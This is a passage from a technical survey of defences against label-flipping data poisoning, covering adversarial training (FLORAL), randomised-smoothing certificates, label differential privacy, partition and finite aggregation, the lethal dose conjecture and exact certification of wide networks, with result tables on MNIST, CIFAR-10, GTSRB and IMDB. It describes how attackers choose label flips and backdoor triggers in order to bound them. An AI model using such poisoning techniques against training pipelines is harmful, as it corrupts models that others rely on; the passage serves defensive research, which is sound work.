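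Zheng and Teng set out to explain 2022 experiments by Pereira and colleagues, in which some augmentations greatly improved accuracy under symmetric noise, even with 80% of labels wrong. Augmentation helped little, and sometimes hurt, when the errors depended on what the images showed. If every image gets the same number of variants and these stay close to the original, the share of wrong labels in each group doesn't change, so augmentation can't remove a wrong majority, whether it arose by chance or from an attack.

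### Training against flips chosen to hurt

Smoothing and loss correction can't remove a wrong majority either. With two classes, both methods give the labels weights that add up to 1 and give the observed label the larger weight. So if more than half of the labels in a group are wrong, wrong labels still get more than half of the group's total weight.

In the thousand-point example, flipping 251 chosen labels gives the agreeing group a margin of −0.008. Smoothing with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 changes this to −0.005, and loss correction that assumes random flips at the overall rate of 25.1% changes it to −0.016. In both cases, the model still misclassifies all 500 points in the group.

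Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, instead train a support vector machine against a simulated attacker. The machine gives every training point a weight λ between zero and a fixed cap. It classifies a new input by adding up its similarities to the training points, each multiplied by that point's label and weight, so points with a large λ do most to hold the boundary in place. Their method, FLORAL, repeats three steps:

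1. The attacker ranks the training points by λ and takes the top 2k.
2. It flips the labels of k of these points, picked at random.
3. The model takes one gradient step on the relabelled data, then adjusts its weights to satisfy the machine's constraints.

Each round applies new flips to the stored labels, so no simulated error lasts long enough for the model to learn it.

The attacker maximises the total λ of the flipped points, while the model minimises its usual training objective. If the attacker instead maximised the hinge loss that the model was minimising, it would pick points far from the boundary, where wrong labels are easy to spot. Bal and colleagues proved that training converges to an equilibrium of this game if it starts close enough to one and takes small enough steps. The theorem does not bound the damage from poisoned labels.

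The tests of FLORAL used Moon, a set of 2,000 artificial points in two curved classes, and IMDB film reviews. For IMDB, the support vector machines used features from RoBERTa, a language model. The table gives test accuracy at the end of training, averaged over five runs. For Moon, the neural network in the table is a small one, and for IMDB it is RoBERTa with its own classifier.

| Data | Labels flipped | FLORAL | Ordinary SVM | Label sanitisation | Neural network |
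|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 0% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 88.1% | 96.0% |
| Moon | 5% | 96.6% | 95.7% | 88.1% | 92.6% |
| Moon | 15% | 91.7% | 82.3% | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Moon | 25% | 76.8% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 64.7% |
| IMDB | 10% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.1% | 90.3% |
| IMDB | 25% | 89.0% | 88.9% | 87.7% | 86.1% |
| IMDB | 40% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 70.6% | 77.2% |

On the Moon dataset, FLORAL scored up to nine percentage points higher than an ordinary support vector machine (SVM) and lost almost nothing on clean data. Part of the gain may come from repairing labels, since FLORAL effectively corrected 25% to 35% of the poisoned ones. On IMDB, most of its advantage over RoBERTa came from using an SVM. With 40% of labels flipped, an ordinary SVM raised accuracy from RoBERTa's 77.2% to 85.8%, and FLORAL added only 0.6 points.

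Unlike the simulated attacker, the attackers in these tests did not read the model's weights during training. Bal and colleagues used a linear classifier to choose which Moon labels to flip and a separate RoBERTa model to choose the IMDB labels, then trained FLORAL on the altered data. FLORAL also did better than its rivals against the earlier published attacks of Xiao and colleagues and of Paudice and colleagues. Bal and colleagues acknowledge that FLORAL's effectiveness may vary under other attacks.

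None of the studies of smoothing, loss correction, fresh noise or augmentation tested its method against an attacker who knew the method and chose the training labels accordingly. FLORAL comes closest to such a test, but an attacker who knows FLORAL is in use could simulate the whole training process and keep the label flips that do the most damage.

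## Random flips turned into a guarantee against chosen flips, 2020 to 2026

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, used random label flips to prove a guarantee for each of a classifier's predictions. Each prediction has a certified radius, a number of training labels that any attacker could flip without changing it. Earlier bounds on average loss did not guarantee individual predictions.

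### A vote over noisy copies

The method adapts randomised smoothing, a defence for image classifiers. An attacker can often make a network misread a photograph by changing its pixels slightly. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of the photograph, each with different random noise added to the pixels, and returns the most common answer. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's changes, noisy copies of the altered photograph look much like noisy copies of the original. The proportion of copies that receive each answer can then change only a little, so an answer with a large majority remains the most common. This argument does not depend on how the network works.

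Rosenfeld and colleagues noticed that it holds for any function with a yes-or-no answer. They treated the whole process of training a model and classifying one test input as a single function of the training labels. For two classes, their smoothed classifier does the following:

1. Flip each training label independently with probability q.
2. Train a model on the result and let it vote on the test input.
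3. Do this for every possible pattern of flips, weight each vote by the probability of its pattern, and return the class with the larger share.

Breiman's ensembles also voted over training sets with different random flips, but he used the vote to improve accuracy, whereas here it limits what an attacker can do. The attacker flips r labels, and the defender then flips labels at random. Any training set that could arise without the attack can still arise with it, but with a different probability.

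Suppose q = 0.1 and the winning class has a vote share p of 0.99. The attacker flips one label. In the worst case, the opposing 1% of votes all came from training sets in which the random noise had flipped that label. Those sets made up 10% of the total before the attack and make up 90% after it, so the opposing share grows ninefold, to 9%. A second flip could multiply it by nine again, to 81%, and overturn the majority. The defender can therefore certify this prediction against one flip but not two.

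### The certificate

Rosenfeld and colleagues derived a simple formula for any number of flips. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. For a label that the attacker has flipped, the ratio is (1 − q)/q with probability 1 − q, and q/(1 − q) with probability q. The divergence is therefore

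(1 − q) ln((1 − q)/q) + q ln(q/(1 − q)) = (1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q).

The random flips are independent, so the total divergence is the sum of the divergences for each label. Labels that the attacker did not flip contribute zero, so if the attacker flips r labels, the total is r(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q).

Reducing each training set to a single vote discards information, which can never increase the divergence. To overturn the majority, the attack has to bring the vote share down from p to one half. The divergence between an even vote and the original one is

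½ ln(½/p) + ½ ln(½/(1 − p)) = −½ ln(4p(1 − p)).

If r flips cause less divergence than this, they cannot change the prediction. The certificate is therefore

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))).

For p = 0.99, the numerator is ln 0.0396, or −3.23. At q = 0.1 the formula gives 0.92, so it certifies no flips, although the direct argument above certified one. The formula is simple but loose, and a tighter method extends the direct argument to any r. It sorts the possible training sets by how many of the r attacked labels the random noise had flipped, then assigns the opposing votes to the sets whose probability rises most. This takes more computation, but Rosenfeld and colleagues found that it certifies about twice as many flips.

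| Flip rate q | Flips certified by the formula at p = 0.99 | Flips certified by the tighter method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.45 | 80 | about 130 |

### More noise weakens the vote

At q = 0.45, agreement in the vote would usually be lower than the 99% the table assumes, so the table makes heavy noise look more attractive than it usually is. By Angluin and Laird's factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², a learner with 45% of its labels flipped needs about 100 times as many examples as one with clean labels.

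For example, each model predicts the majority label for a group of 21 identical training points, so it votes wrongly when the random noise flips 11 or more of the labels.

| Flip rate q | Vote share p | Flips certified by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.999% | 3 |
| 0.3 | 97.4% | 3 |
| 0.45 | 68% | 3 |

More noise reduces the effect of each attacked label, but here it also narrows the majority enough to cancel the gain. The formula also understates the vote's robustness, since this vote would withstand 10 flips.

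The drawback of light noise is that it requires an almost unanimous vote. At q = 0.0001, the formula certifies 23 flips only if the opposing share is below 10⁻¹⁸⁴. Nobody could establish a share that small by training models and counting their votes. If 10,000 models all agreed, a defender could be 99.9% confident only that the opposing share was below 0.07%. That bound would certify one flip at q = 0.1 and eight at q = 0.3.

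### One sum in place of thousands of models

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided sampling by using linear least squares, which fits a weighted sum of features to labels of 0 and 1. The fitted model's output for a test input can be rewritten as a weighted sum of the training labels:

s = Σ αᵢyᵢ, where α = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹h.

Here X holds the features of the training examples, h holds those of the test input, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The model predicts class 1 if s is at least ½. The coefficients αᵢ don't depend on the labels, so flipping label i adds αᵢ to s or subtracts it, and the model doesn't need retraining. The remaining task is to work out how often random flips push s to the other side of ½.

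A Chernoff bound answers it with one formula. For any t > 0, the quantity exp(t(½ − s)) is at least 1 whenever s is ½ or less, so its average is at least the probability of that event. The labels flip independently, so the average splits into a product:

Pr(s ≤ ½) ≤ exp(t/2) × Π E[exp(−tαᵢyᵢ)].

Each factor has two terms, one for a flipped label and one for an unflipped label. A standard numerical method finds the t that minimises the right-hand side, which gives an upper limit on the opposing share and so a lower limit on p. The final algorithm uses no random numbers, and its certificates hold with certainty. On most of the data sets, certifying a prediction took about as long as making one with a neural network.

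The guarantee requires a linear model, and the model's features can't be learned from the poisoned labels, because an attacker could then corrupt the features. To classify handwritten 1s and 7s, Rosenfeld and colleagues learned features from the other eight digits. For Dogfish, the set of dog and fish photographs that Steinhardt and colleagues had used, Rosenfeld's group trained a network on ImageNet without any images labelled dog or fish.

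### How many flips it certified

On Dogfish, a simple attack on an undefended network could change the prediction for more than 99% of test images with at most 23 flips each. The smoothed classifier with q = 0.0001 classified 81.3% of test images correctly with a guarantee that no set of 23 flips could change those answers. This percentage, called certified accuracy, stayed above 50% up to 100 flips, or 5.6% of the training set. These guarantees hold even if the attacker chooses a new set of flips for each test image.

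Classifiers trained on 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s tolerated much more noise. The first row below gives an undefended network's accuracy under the strongest attack Rosenfeld and colleagues tried, so a better attack could lower it. The other rows are guarantees. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score about 50% at any number of flips.

| Classifier | 1 flip | 100 flips | 500 flips | 1,000 flips | 2,000 flips |
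|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.0% | 91.6% | 46.7% | 15.0% | 0.7% |
| q = 0.3 | 94.0% | 89.2% | 74.7% | 57.3% | 40.9% |
| q = 0.4 | 86.6% | 82.5% | 71.5% | 62.8% | 50.7% |
| q = 0.45 | 78.6% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 65.6% | 59.5% |
| q = 0.475 | 72.9% | 71.2% | 68.7% | 66.7% | 63.8% |

On this easy task, heavier noise lowered accuracy when few labels were flipped and raised it when many were. Rosenfeld and colleagues report that even without an attack, their classifier was 94.5% accurate, compared with 99.1% for the undefended network. Both the noise and the penalty on large weights contributed to this drop. Without the penalty, accuracy was close to 100%, but the certificates were much weaker.

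On harder data, light noise was usually better. At 25 flips on Dogfish, certified accuracy was 80.8% with q = 0.0001 but 70.3% with q = 0.05. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training labels, the best setting certified 71.8% of test images at one flip and 44.9% at 200 flips. The IMDB film reviews were again the most vulnerable. With q = 0.01, ordinary accuracy was 79.1%, but certified accuracy was 62.8% at one flip and 53.9% at 100 flips (0.4% of the training set).

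Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked their own classifier, flipping the labels with the most harmful coefficients. On the 1s and 7s, accuracy under this attack was less than 10 percentage points above the guaranteed level, so the guarantees were not far below what the classifier could withstand. The proof holds the inputs fixed while the labels change, so it does not support their suggestion that the method also covers attacks that subtly alter training images.

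### The same flips protect privacy

Random flips had a much older use in surveys. In 1965, the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, in which people answer a sensitive question truthfully with a known probability and otherwise give a false answer. A single answer then reveals little, but a researcher can still estimate the overall rate.

Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, applied this to training labels that are sensitive, such as a person's income or film ratings. A training algorithm has label differential privacy at level ε if changing one person's label multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. With K classes, randomised response achieves this by keeping the true label with probability

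e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

and otherwise drawing one of the other classes at random. With two classes, the flip rate q is 1/(e^ε + 1), so

ε = ln((1 − q)/q).

At q = 0.1, ε is ln 9, so e^ε is 9, the factor of increase in the argument about one flip. A lower ε means stronger privacy and noisier labels.

A privacy guarantee for one person extends to groups, since changing r labels multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^(rε). This also limits poisoning, because an attacker with r flips can raise the opposing vote share from 1 − p to at most (1 − p)e^(rε), and the majority vote cannot change while that share is below one half. At p = 0.99, this certifies 1, 4 and 19 flips at flip rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0, 4 and 80 from the KL formula. The privacy bound certifies more flips at low noise but far fewer near one half, because it uses the worst-case noise on every attacked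 label, while the KL divergence averages over the noise.

A private learner draws the noise once, trains on those labels for every epoch and releases the result. Its guarantee covers the probabilities of different outcomes, so one unlucky draw can still produce a bad model. The smoothed classifier takes a vote over every possible draw. This removes the randomness from its answer but also the privacy, because the answer now depends on the exact labels.

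Label noise reduces accuracy more when there are many classes. At ε = 1, randomised response keeps the true label 73% of the time with two classes but only 23% of the time with ten. Ghazi and colleagues reduced this loss by using a rough prediction to narrow the choice to the most likely classes before randomising. If two classes remain and the true label is one of them, the method keeps it with 73% probability. If the true label has been excluded, the method picks one of the two at random. They proved that, with the optimal number of classes, this method gives the highest possible chance of keeping the true label at a given privacy level.

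### Private learners under attack

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, had already proposed differential privacy as a general defence against poisoning. Their learners protect whole examples rather than labels alone, and add noise to the training objective or to the finished model. The attacker can change, add or delete up to k examples, and tries to reduce a measure of how far the trained model is from the attacker's goal.

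If the cost is never negative, its average after an attacker changes k examples is at least e^(−kε) times its average on clean data. Reducing it by a factor of τ therefore takes at least ln(τ)/ε changes. At ε = 0.1, halving the cost takes at least 7 changes, and reducing it tenfold takes at least 24. The proof covers any attack and any learner with this level of privacy. The protection weakens quickly as the number of changes grows, and with 100 changes at the same ε, the bound allows the cost to fall by a factor of 22,000.

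Real attacks did less damage than the bound allowed. In a test with 317 training points and ε = 0.1, one attack tried to steer a logistic regression towards parameters of the attacker's choice. The attacker's objective, where lower values mean closer to the target, was 3.43 when the attacker moved 10 points and 1.20 when the attacker could move them all. Another attack, on records of 310 orthopaedic patients, tried to make ten abnormal cases look normal and succeeded when the attacker could alter enough records. Ma and colleagues could not tell whether the gap between attack and bound meant that private learners were safer than the bound guaranteed or that their attacks were too weak. In these classification tests the attacker changed only inputs, so the results provide little evidence about resistance to flipped labels.

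### Who acts last

The guarantees so far assume that the defender adds noise after the attacker has acted. In local differential privacy, people randomise their own data before sending it, so a dishonest participant can skip the noise and send any label.

Suppose that half of all true labels are 1, the flip rate is 0.4, and 5% of participants want to inflate the share of 1s. If they lie about their labels but their devices still add the noise, the learner's estimate rises from 50% to 52.5%. If they bypass the noise and send a 1 every time, 52.5% of the received labels are 1s. The learner then corrects for noise with Kearns's formula and estimates (0.525 − 0.4)/0.2 = 62.5%, which makes the effect of the false labels five times as large.

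Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved that this weakness affects every protocol in which participants randomise their own data and send it without further interaction. When privacy is strong or there are many possible answers, a small fraction of attackers can completely hide the true distribution. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, found that order matters in the same way for preference labels. Learning is harder when corruption follows the privacy noise than when it comes first. In smoothing, corruption comes before the noise, provided that the defender collects the labels before flipping any.

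### Label noise combined with small samples

Bagging can also weaken an attack, because if the random samples are small, many of the models are trained on samples with no poisoned examples. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine bagging with random noise on the training inputs, the labels and the test input. Their framework lets the attacker alter a limited number of training examples, and separately sets how far each input can move and whether its label can change.

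An f-divergence compares two distributions by averaging some convex function f of the ratio between their probabilities. The KL divergence is one example. Another is the hockey-stick divergence, which for a threshold β of at least 1 is the largest value, over all events, of

(probability after the attack) − β × (probability before it).

If this divergence is zero at β = e^ε for every attack that changes one label, the noise satisfies differential privacy at level ε. Rose and Oprea use the whole range of thresholds, which gives the strongest certificate that vote shares alone can support if the divergences are exact. They compute the divergence for each source of noise separately and then combine them, so a defender can change one source without deriving a whole new certificate. The framework also yields tight certificates for Rosenfeld and colleagues' random flips. But estimating the vote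 shares requires training many models, 10,000 for each MNIST experiment, whereas least squares needed only a formula.

Their experiments kept each true label with probability 0.9 and also added noise to the images. Compared with plain bagging, the noise helped only on the two tasks with two classes, telling 1s from 7s and aeroplanes from birds, and not on all ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. On the 1s and 7s, bagging with noise certified some predictions even with 3.5% of the training set poisoned. Each model there trained on 30 examples, so about two thirds of the models' training sets would include at least one poisoned example. Plain bagging counts all of those models as lost, so it can certify nothing at that level. With noise, they have some chance of voting as they would have without the attack.

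Rose and Oprea explain the failure with ten classes by how much information the noise destroys. An image can lose detail in many pixels and remain recognisable, but the label is the only thing that tells the model what to learn. The mathematics of smoothing adds another reason. With two classes and a flip rate of 10%, random noise produces the attacker's chosen label 10% of the time. With ten classes, it spreads the same 10% over nine wrong labels, so it produces the attacker's choice only 1.1% of the time and hides the attack less well. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula for K classes, the divergence per flip is

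(1 − Kq/(K − 1)) ln((1 − q)(K − 1)/q).

At a flip rate of q = 0.1, the KL divergence between a label's noisy distributions before and after an attacker changes it is 1.76 with two classes and 3.91 with ten. Lowering the ten-class figure to 1.76 requires a flip rate of about 34%, which gives the models far worse labels to learn from.

Smaller samples involve a similar compromise because they exclude more poisoned examples but leave each model with fewer correct ones. Rose and Oprea do not know how best to balance sampling against noise. They also add image noise and label noise together, so their comparison does not show how much of the improvement on the two-class tasks came from the flipped labels.

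## Guarantees from splitting the data and from exact calculation, 2021 to 2026

Random flips make a vote harder to manipulate, but they also damage the labels that every model learns from. Levine and Feizi showed in *Deep Partition Aggregation* that a vote can resist an attacker without added noise. Their method, partition aggregation, divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and returns the answer with the most votes. Each label belongs to only one part, so an attacker who flips one label can change at most one vote.

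### One flip, one vote

The guarantee fails if one change to the data can move other examples between parts. If a defender assigned examples to the parts in turn, in order of arrival, an attacker could insert an example near the start and move every later one to a different part. Levine and Feizi instead assign each image using only its own pixel values. They add these up, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder as the part's number. They also sort the examples and fix the random seeds before training, so that the same data always produce the same model.

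This version covers attackers who insert or delete whole examples. If the attacker can change only labels, the defender can trust the inputs and learn from all of them. Levine and Feizi first train a network on all the images without labels, for example by having it predict how far an image has been rotated. Flipping labels therefore doesn't change the features the network learns. Every model in the vote starts from these features and uses the labels in its own part only to learn how the features relate to the classes. Levine and Feizi sort the images and assign them to parts by their position in the sorted list, which keeps the parts equal in size.

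Suppose the winning class has n₁ votes and another class has n₂. One flip can at most move a vote from the winner to the other class, which reduces the lead by two. The winner is therefore certain to survive

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

flips, where the brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the other class would win a tie and 0 if it would lose. Ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed list. The certified radius is the smallest r over all the other classes.

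For example, suppose 50 models cast 40 votes for "cat", 8 for "dog" and 2 for other classes. After 16 well-placed flips, cat and dog have 24 votes each. The tie goes to whichever comes first in the list of classes, so the certified radius is 16 if that is cat and 15 if it is dog. On CIFAR-10, 16 flips would be 0.03% of the training labels.

The table gives results for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The number of flips is the largest at which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

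| Data | Parts | Labels per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Flips certified | Share of training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 | 0.81% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 | 1.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 | 0.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 | 0.78% |
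| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 96.4% | 97.1% | 25 | 0.06% |
| GTSRB | 400 | 98 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 | 0.45% |

A vote among k models can certify a prediction against at most k/2 label flips, so large certificates require splitting the data into many parts, which leaves each model few labels to learn from. Voting makes up for much of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 1,000 lowered each model's accuracy by 13 percentage points but the vote's accuracy by less than two. By comparison, Rosenfeld and colleagues' method, which uses random flips, certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 175 flips. On all ten MNIST digits, their method was less than 60% accurate even without an attack.

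Most of the robustness on CIFAR-10 depends on trusting the images. If the attacker can also insert and delete images, the defender can't safely learn features from the whole set. With the data split into 50 parts under this threat, accuracy was 70.2%, and half of the test images were safe from up to only nine insertions or deletions, or 0.02% of the data. With 1,000 parts, accuracy was 44.5%, so no certificate could cover half of the images.

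Levine and Feizi split a training set of handwritten 1s and 7s as finely as possible, giving each of the 13,007 labels its own part. An algorithm first sorts the images into two clusters without using labels. Each label then counts as one vote on which cluster contains the 1s. About 4% of the labels disagree with the clusters even before an attack. The vote was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the labels. Both clusters share one vote, so an attacker needs a majority of all the labels, whereas a majority in half of the data was enough in the thousand-point example. This works only because the images fall into two clusters that closely match the classes.

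The certificates also cover backdoors, because a defender can compute one for an image that contains a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger alone must not cause models trained on clean data to misclassify the image.

### Overlapping samples and run-offs

Jia, Cao and Gong (2021) derived certificates for bagging. Bagging's random samples overlap, so one flipped label can reach several models, but the share of models affected can still be similar to that with separate parts. Levine and Feizi calculated that if 200 of 60,000 labels are flipped and each model uses 50 labels, an average of 15.4% of random samples would contain a flipped label, compared with at most 16.7% of separate parts.

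With bagging, a defender can only estimate the vote shares, so the certificate must allow for errors in the estimates and still has a small chance of being wrong. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) compared the published results for CIFAR-10. With 10 poisoned examples, partition aggregation certified more than 46% of test images, and methods based on random samples certified less than 40%. With 20, the figures were about 34% and less than 25%. The random methods also allowed a 0.1% chance of error, although they covered a somewhat wider range of attacks.

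Wang and colleagues' own method, finite aggregation, lets the parts overlap in a fixed pattern. In the example with 50 parts, a defender could instead divide the data into 200 smaller parts and train 200 models on four parts each. Each model is still trained on a fiftieth of the data, and each label is used to train four models. If the vote shares stay the same, cat gets 160 votes and dog gets 32.

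Ordinary partition aggregation has to assume that every flip hits a model that voted for cat. The equivalent assumption here is that all four models affected by a flip voted for cat, so each flip reduces the lead of 128 by eight, and the radius is again 16. But on average only 3.2 of the four voted for cat, and some already voted for dog, so a flip reduces the lead by 6.56 on average. If all the small parts were average, the radius would be 19. An attacker would choose the most damaging parts, so the true radius lies between 16 and 19.

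With 50 parts on CIFAR-10, finite aggregation raised the share of test images certified against ten insertions or deletions from 46.4% to 50.3%. This was the largest gain on that data set, and it required 1,600 models instead of 50.

These figures are for an attacker who can choose different poison for each test image. One set of changes usually can't damage every prediction at once, so average accuracy under a single attack is somewhat higher. With CIFAR-10 split into 50 parts and one insertion or deletion, Wang and colleagues could certify 67.9% of the images individually and guarantee an average accuracy of 68.8%.

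*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting. The two classes with the most votes go through, and each model then votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. This makes use of how models score the classes they didn't choose, which a single round ignores. Suppose 50 models cast 22 votes for cat, 18 for dog and 10 for horse. Cat leads by only four votes, so ordinary partition aggregation can certify the prediction against at most two flips. If all ten models that chose horse score cat above dog, cat wins the second round by 32 to 18. The certificate must also rule out attacks that change which two classes go through.

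### How much poison any defence can survive

All these methods involve the same compromise as bagging with small samples. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjectured in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that no defence can avoid it. If the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify an input accurately, then under their conjecture no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones. The attacker in their conjecture knows the distribution of clean data and can insert and remove examples.

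The reasoning is that if one example in n is poisoned, a sample large enough to learn from will usually contain poison. The conjecture excludes learners that ignore the data, because one that always answers "cat" is right about cats however the attacker changes the data. The conjecture also applies to each input separately, because some inputs are harder to learn than others.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three idealised tasks:

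- Each of k classes is a single recognisable cluster, and the learner only has to match names to clusters. This takes on the order of k examples, and poisoning a share of about 1/k defeats any learner.
- The data contain m inputs with unrelated labels, which the learner has to memorise. The figures are about m examples and a share of 1/m.
- The classes are round, overlapping clouds of points. Inputs that are almost as close to a second cloud as to their own need more examples and can tolerate less poison.

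The proofs compare two possible worlds, much as Kearns and Li did to bound the malicious noise a learner can tolerate. Suppose the worlds require different answers but differ in only 2% of their data. A learner needs at least 25 examples before its chance of giving a particular answer can differ by 50 percentage points between them. An attacker who alters an average of 2% of the data can make one world look exactly like the other. If the worlds are more similar, the learner needs more examples and the attacker has to change less data.

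If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation is close to the best possible defence. With parts of n examples each, it tolerates about N/(2n) poisoned examples times the winner's lead as a share of the votes. That is a constant fraction of the conjectured limit, provided the models learn as efficiently as possible. The 1s and 7s fit this pattern because, once the images are clustered, one label is usually enough to name both clusters. So n is 1, and the vote tolerates nearly half of the labels being wrong.

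The experiments support the advice to look for more efficient learners. On CIFAR-10, a better set of altered training images let models reach the same accuracy with half the data. Wang and colleagues could therefore use about twice as many parts, which roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples they could certify without reducing accuracy. On GTSRB, the models needed only a quarter to a third of the data, and the number of poisoned examples certified more than tripled.

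Wang and colleagues also found that partition aggregation's certificates were about as strong as those of certified nearest-neighbour classifiers when both methods used the same ready-made image features. The nearest-neighbour classifiers had looked like a counterexample because they tolerated much more poison than partition aggregation when low accuracy was acceptable. But only they had used these features, which reduce the number of examples a classifier needs.

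Neither experiment tests whether another defence could do much better, so the three proofs are the only evidence for the upper limit. The conjecture also omits constant factors, so it cannot give an exact limit for a real data set.

These results concern targeted poisoning, in which the attacker tries to make the model give the wrong answer for one known input. This can take far less poison than Kearns and Li's limit of ε/(1 + ε), which concerns average error. If copies of the input make up 1% of the data and no other inputs help to predict its label, the attacker can succeed by flipping just over half of the copies' labels, or about 0.5% of all labels.

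Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) studied when learning remains possible under such attacks. According to Wang and colleagues, they showed that a defence exists if the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the training set, so that the poisoned share tends to zero. The conjecture would instead set a threshold of about 1/n for that share. An earlier theorem gave an attack that replaces only about √N examples, or roughly 220 out of 50,000. It works only if the attacker already has a non-negligible chance of success without any poison, so it does not threaten a learner that is almost always right.

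### The worst flips for a very wide network

Partition aggregation assumes that one flipped label is enough to change a model's vote, which is often far too pessimistic for a model trained on 1,000 labels. Calculating the true number of flips needed means solving the attacker's nested problem, in which each set of flips produces a different trained model. This is easier for very wide networks because, in the limit of infinite width, they make the same predictions as a kernel method.

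A kernel method adds up the training labels, giving more weight to those of similar inputs. The neural tangent kernel measures the similarity of two inputs to a wide network based on how closely their gradients align, averaged over random starting parameters. A wide network trained with a hinge loss behaves like a support vector machine (SVM) with this kernel.

Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) used this equivalence in LabelCert, the first exact certificate for neural networks against poisoning. They replaced the training step with the equations that its solution must satisfy, then gave the problem to a solver that handles both integer and continuous variables. Its worst-case running time grows exponentially, so the method works for a few hundred labels at most.

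Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, found a way to remove the nested problem. As in FLORAL, each training point i has a weight αᵢ between zero and a cap C. Training minimises an objective whose slope with respect to αᵢ is

Σⱼ yᵢyⱼαⱼQᵢⱼ − 1,

where Qᵢⱼ is the similarity of points i and j. No weight exceeds C, so the sum is at most C Σⱼ|Qᵢⱼ|. If C is small enough to keep this below 1 for every point, the slope is always negative. Every weight then rises to the cap, whatever the labels are. The prediction for a test input t is simply the sign of

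Σᵢ yᵢQₜᵢ.

Each label contributes a fixed amount to this sum, and flipping a label reverses its contribution. To change a positive prediction, the attacker has to flip labels whose contributions add up to more than half the total. The attacker needs the fewest flips when starting with the largest contribution and working down. For example, if six labels contribute 5, 4, 3, 2, −1 and −1, the total is 12. Flipping the label that contributes 5 leaves 2, and also flipping the one that contributes 4 leaves −6. No single flip lowers the total more than the first, so the certified radius is exactly 1.

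Mohgaonkar and colleagues call this method ScaLabelCert and prove that it is exact for a single model with any number of classes. Sorting the contributions dominates its running time. The small cap can reduce accuracy. They describe accuracy on CIFAR-10 as still competitive, but Gosch, Chen and colleagues consider the loss a drawback in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026).

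Sorting also works for networks trained with squared error, which behave like kernel regression. Their predictions are weighted sums of the labels, with weights that don't depend on the labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear model has the same form, so a defender who leaves out the random noise can calculate its worst label flips exactly.

ScaLabelCert certified some correct predictions of a single wide network trained on all of CIFAR-10 at up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels. A vote of 1,000 models can't certify any beyond 500 flips. But the network had no non-linear units, so it was a linear model on top of ready-made features from SimCLR, a method for learning image features without labels. The certificate assumes that an attacker can't influence those features.

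### Fewer and sturdier models

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also combined exact calculation with partitions in a method called EnsembleCert. For each model and class, they calculate how many flips would make the model vote for that class. They then find the set of vote changes that would overturn the result with the fewest flips. Suppose every model takes five flips to change in the example with 40 votes for cat and 8 for dog. If cat wins ties, an attacker has to change 17 votes, which takes 85 flips, so the certified radius is 84 instead of 16.

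The table shows the median radius among correctly classified test images, using kernel regression with a strong penalty on large weights.

| Data | Parts | Median flips certified | Share of training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 219 | 0.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 173 | 0.35% |
| MNIST | 12 | 356 | 0.59% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 82 | 0.14% |

On CIFAR-10, splitting the data into ten parts certified 26.5% more flips than splitting it into 1,000, with a hundredth as many models. Levine and Feizi had already certified more, 392 flips with 1,000 parts, and their median also counted misclassified images. Their models were different, and probably agreed more often when each had only 50 labels. The comparison within the table shows that dividing the data further can weaken a vote among models that are already hard to change.

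The result depends on the penalty. With a very weak penalty, a few label flips could change any model's vote, and the median on CIFAR-10 rose almost in proportion to the number of parts. With somewhat stronger penalties, the median fell as the number of parts increased.

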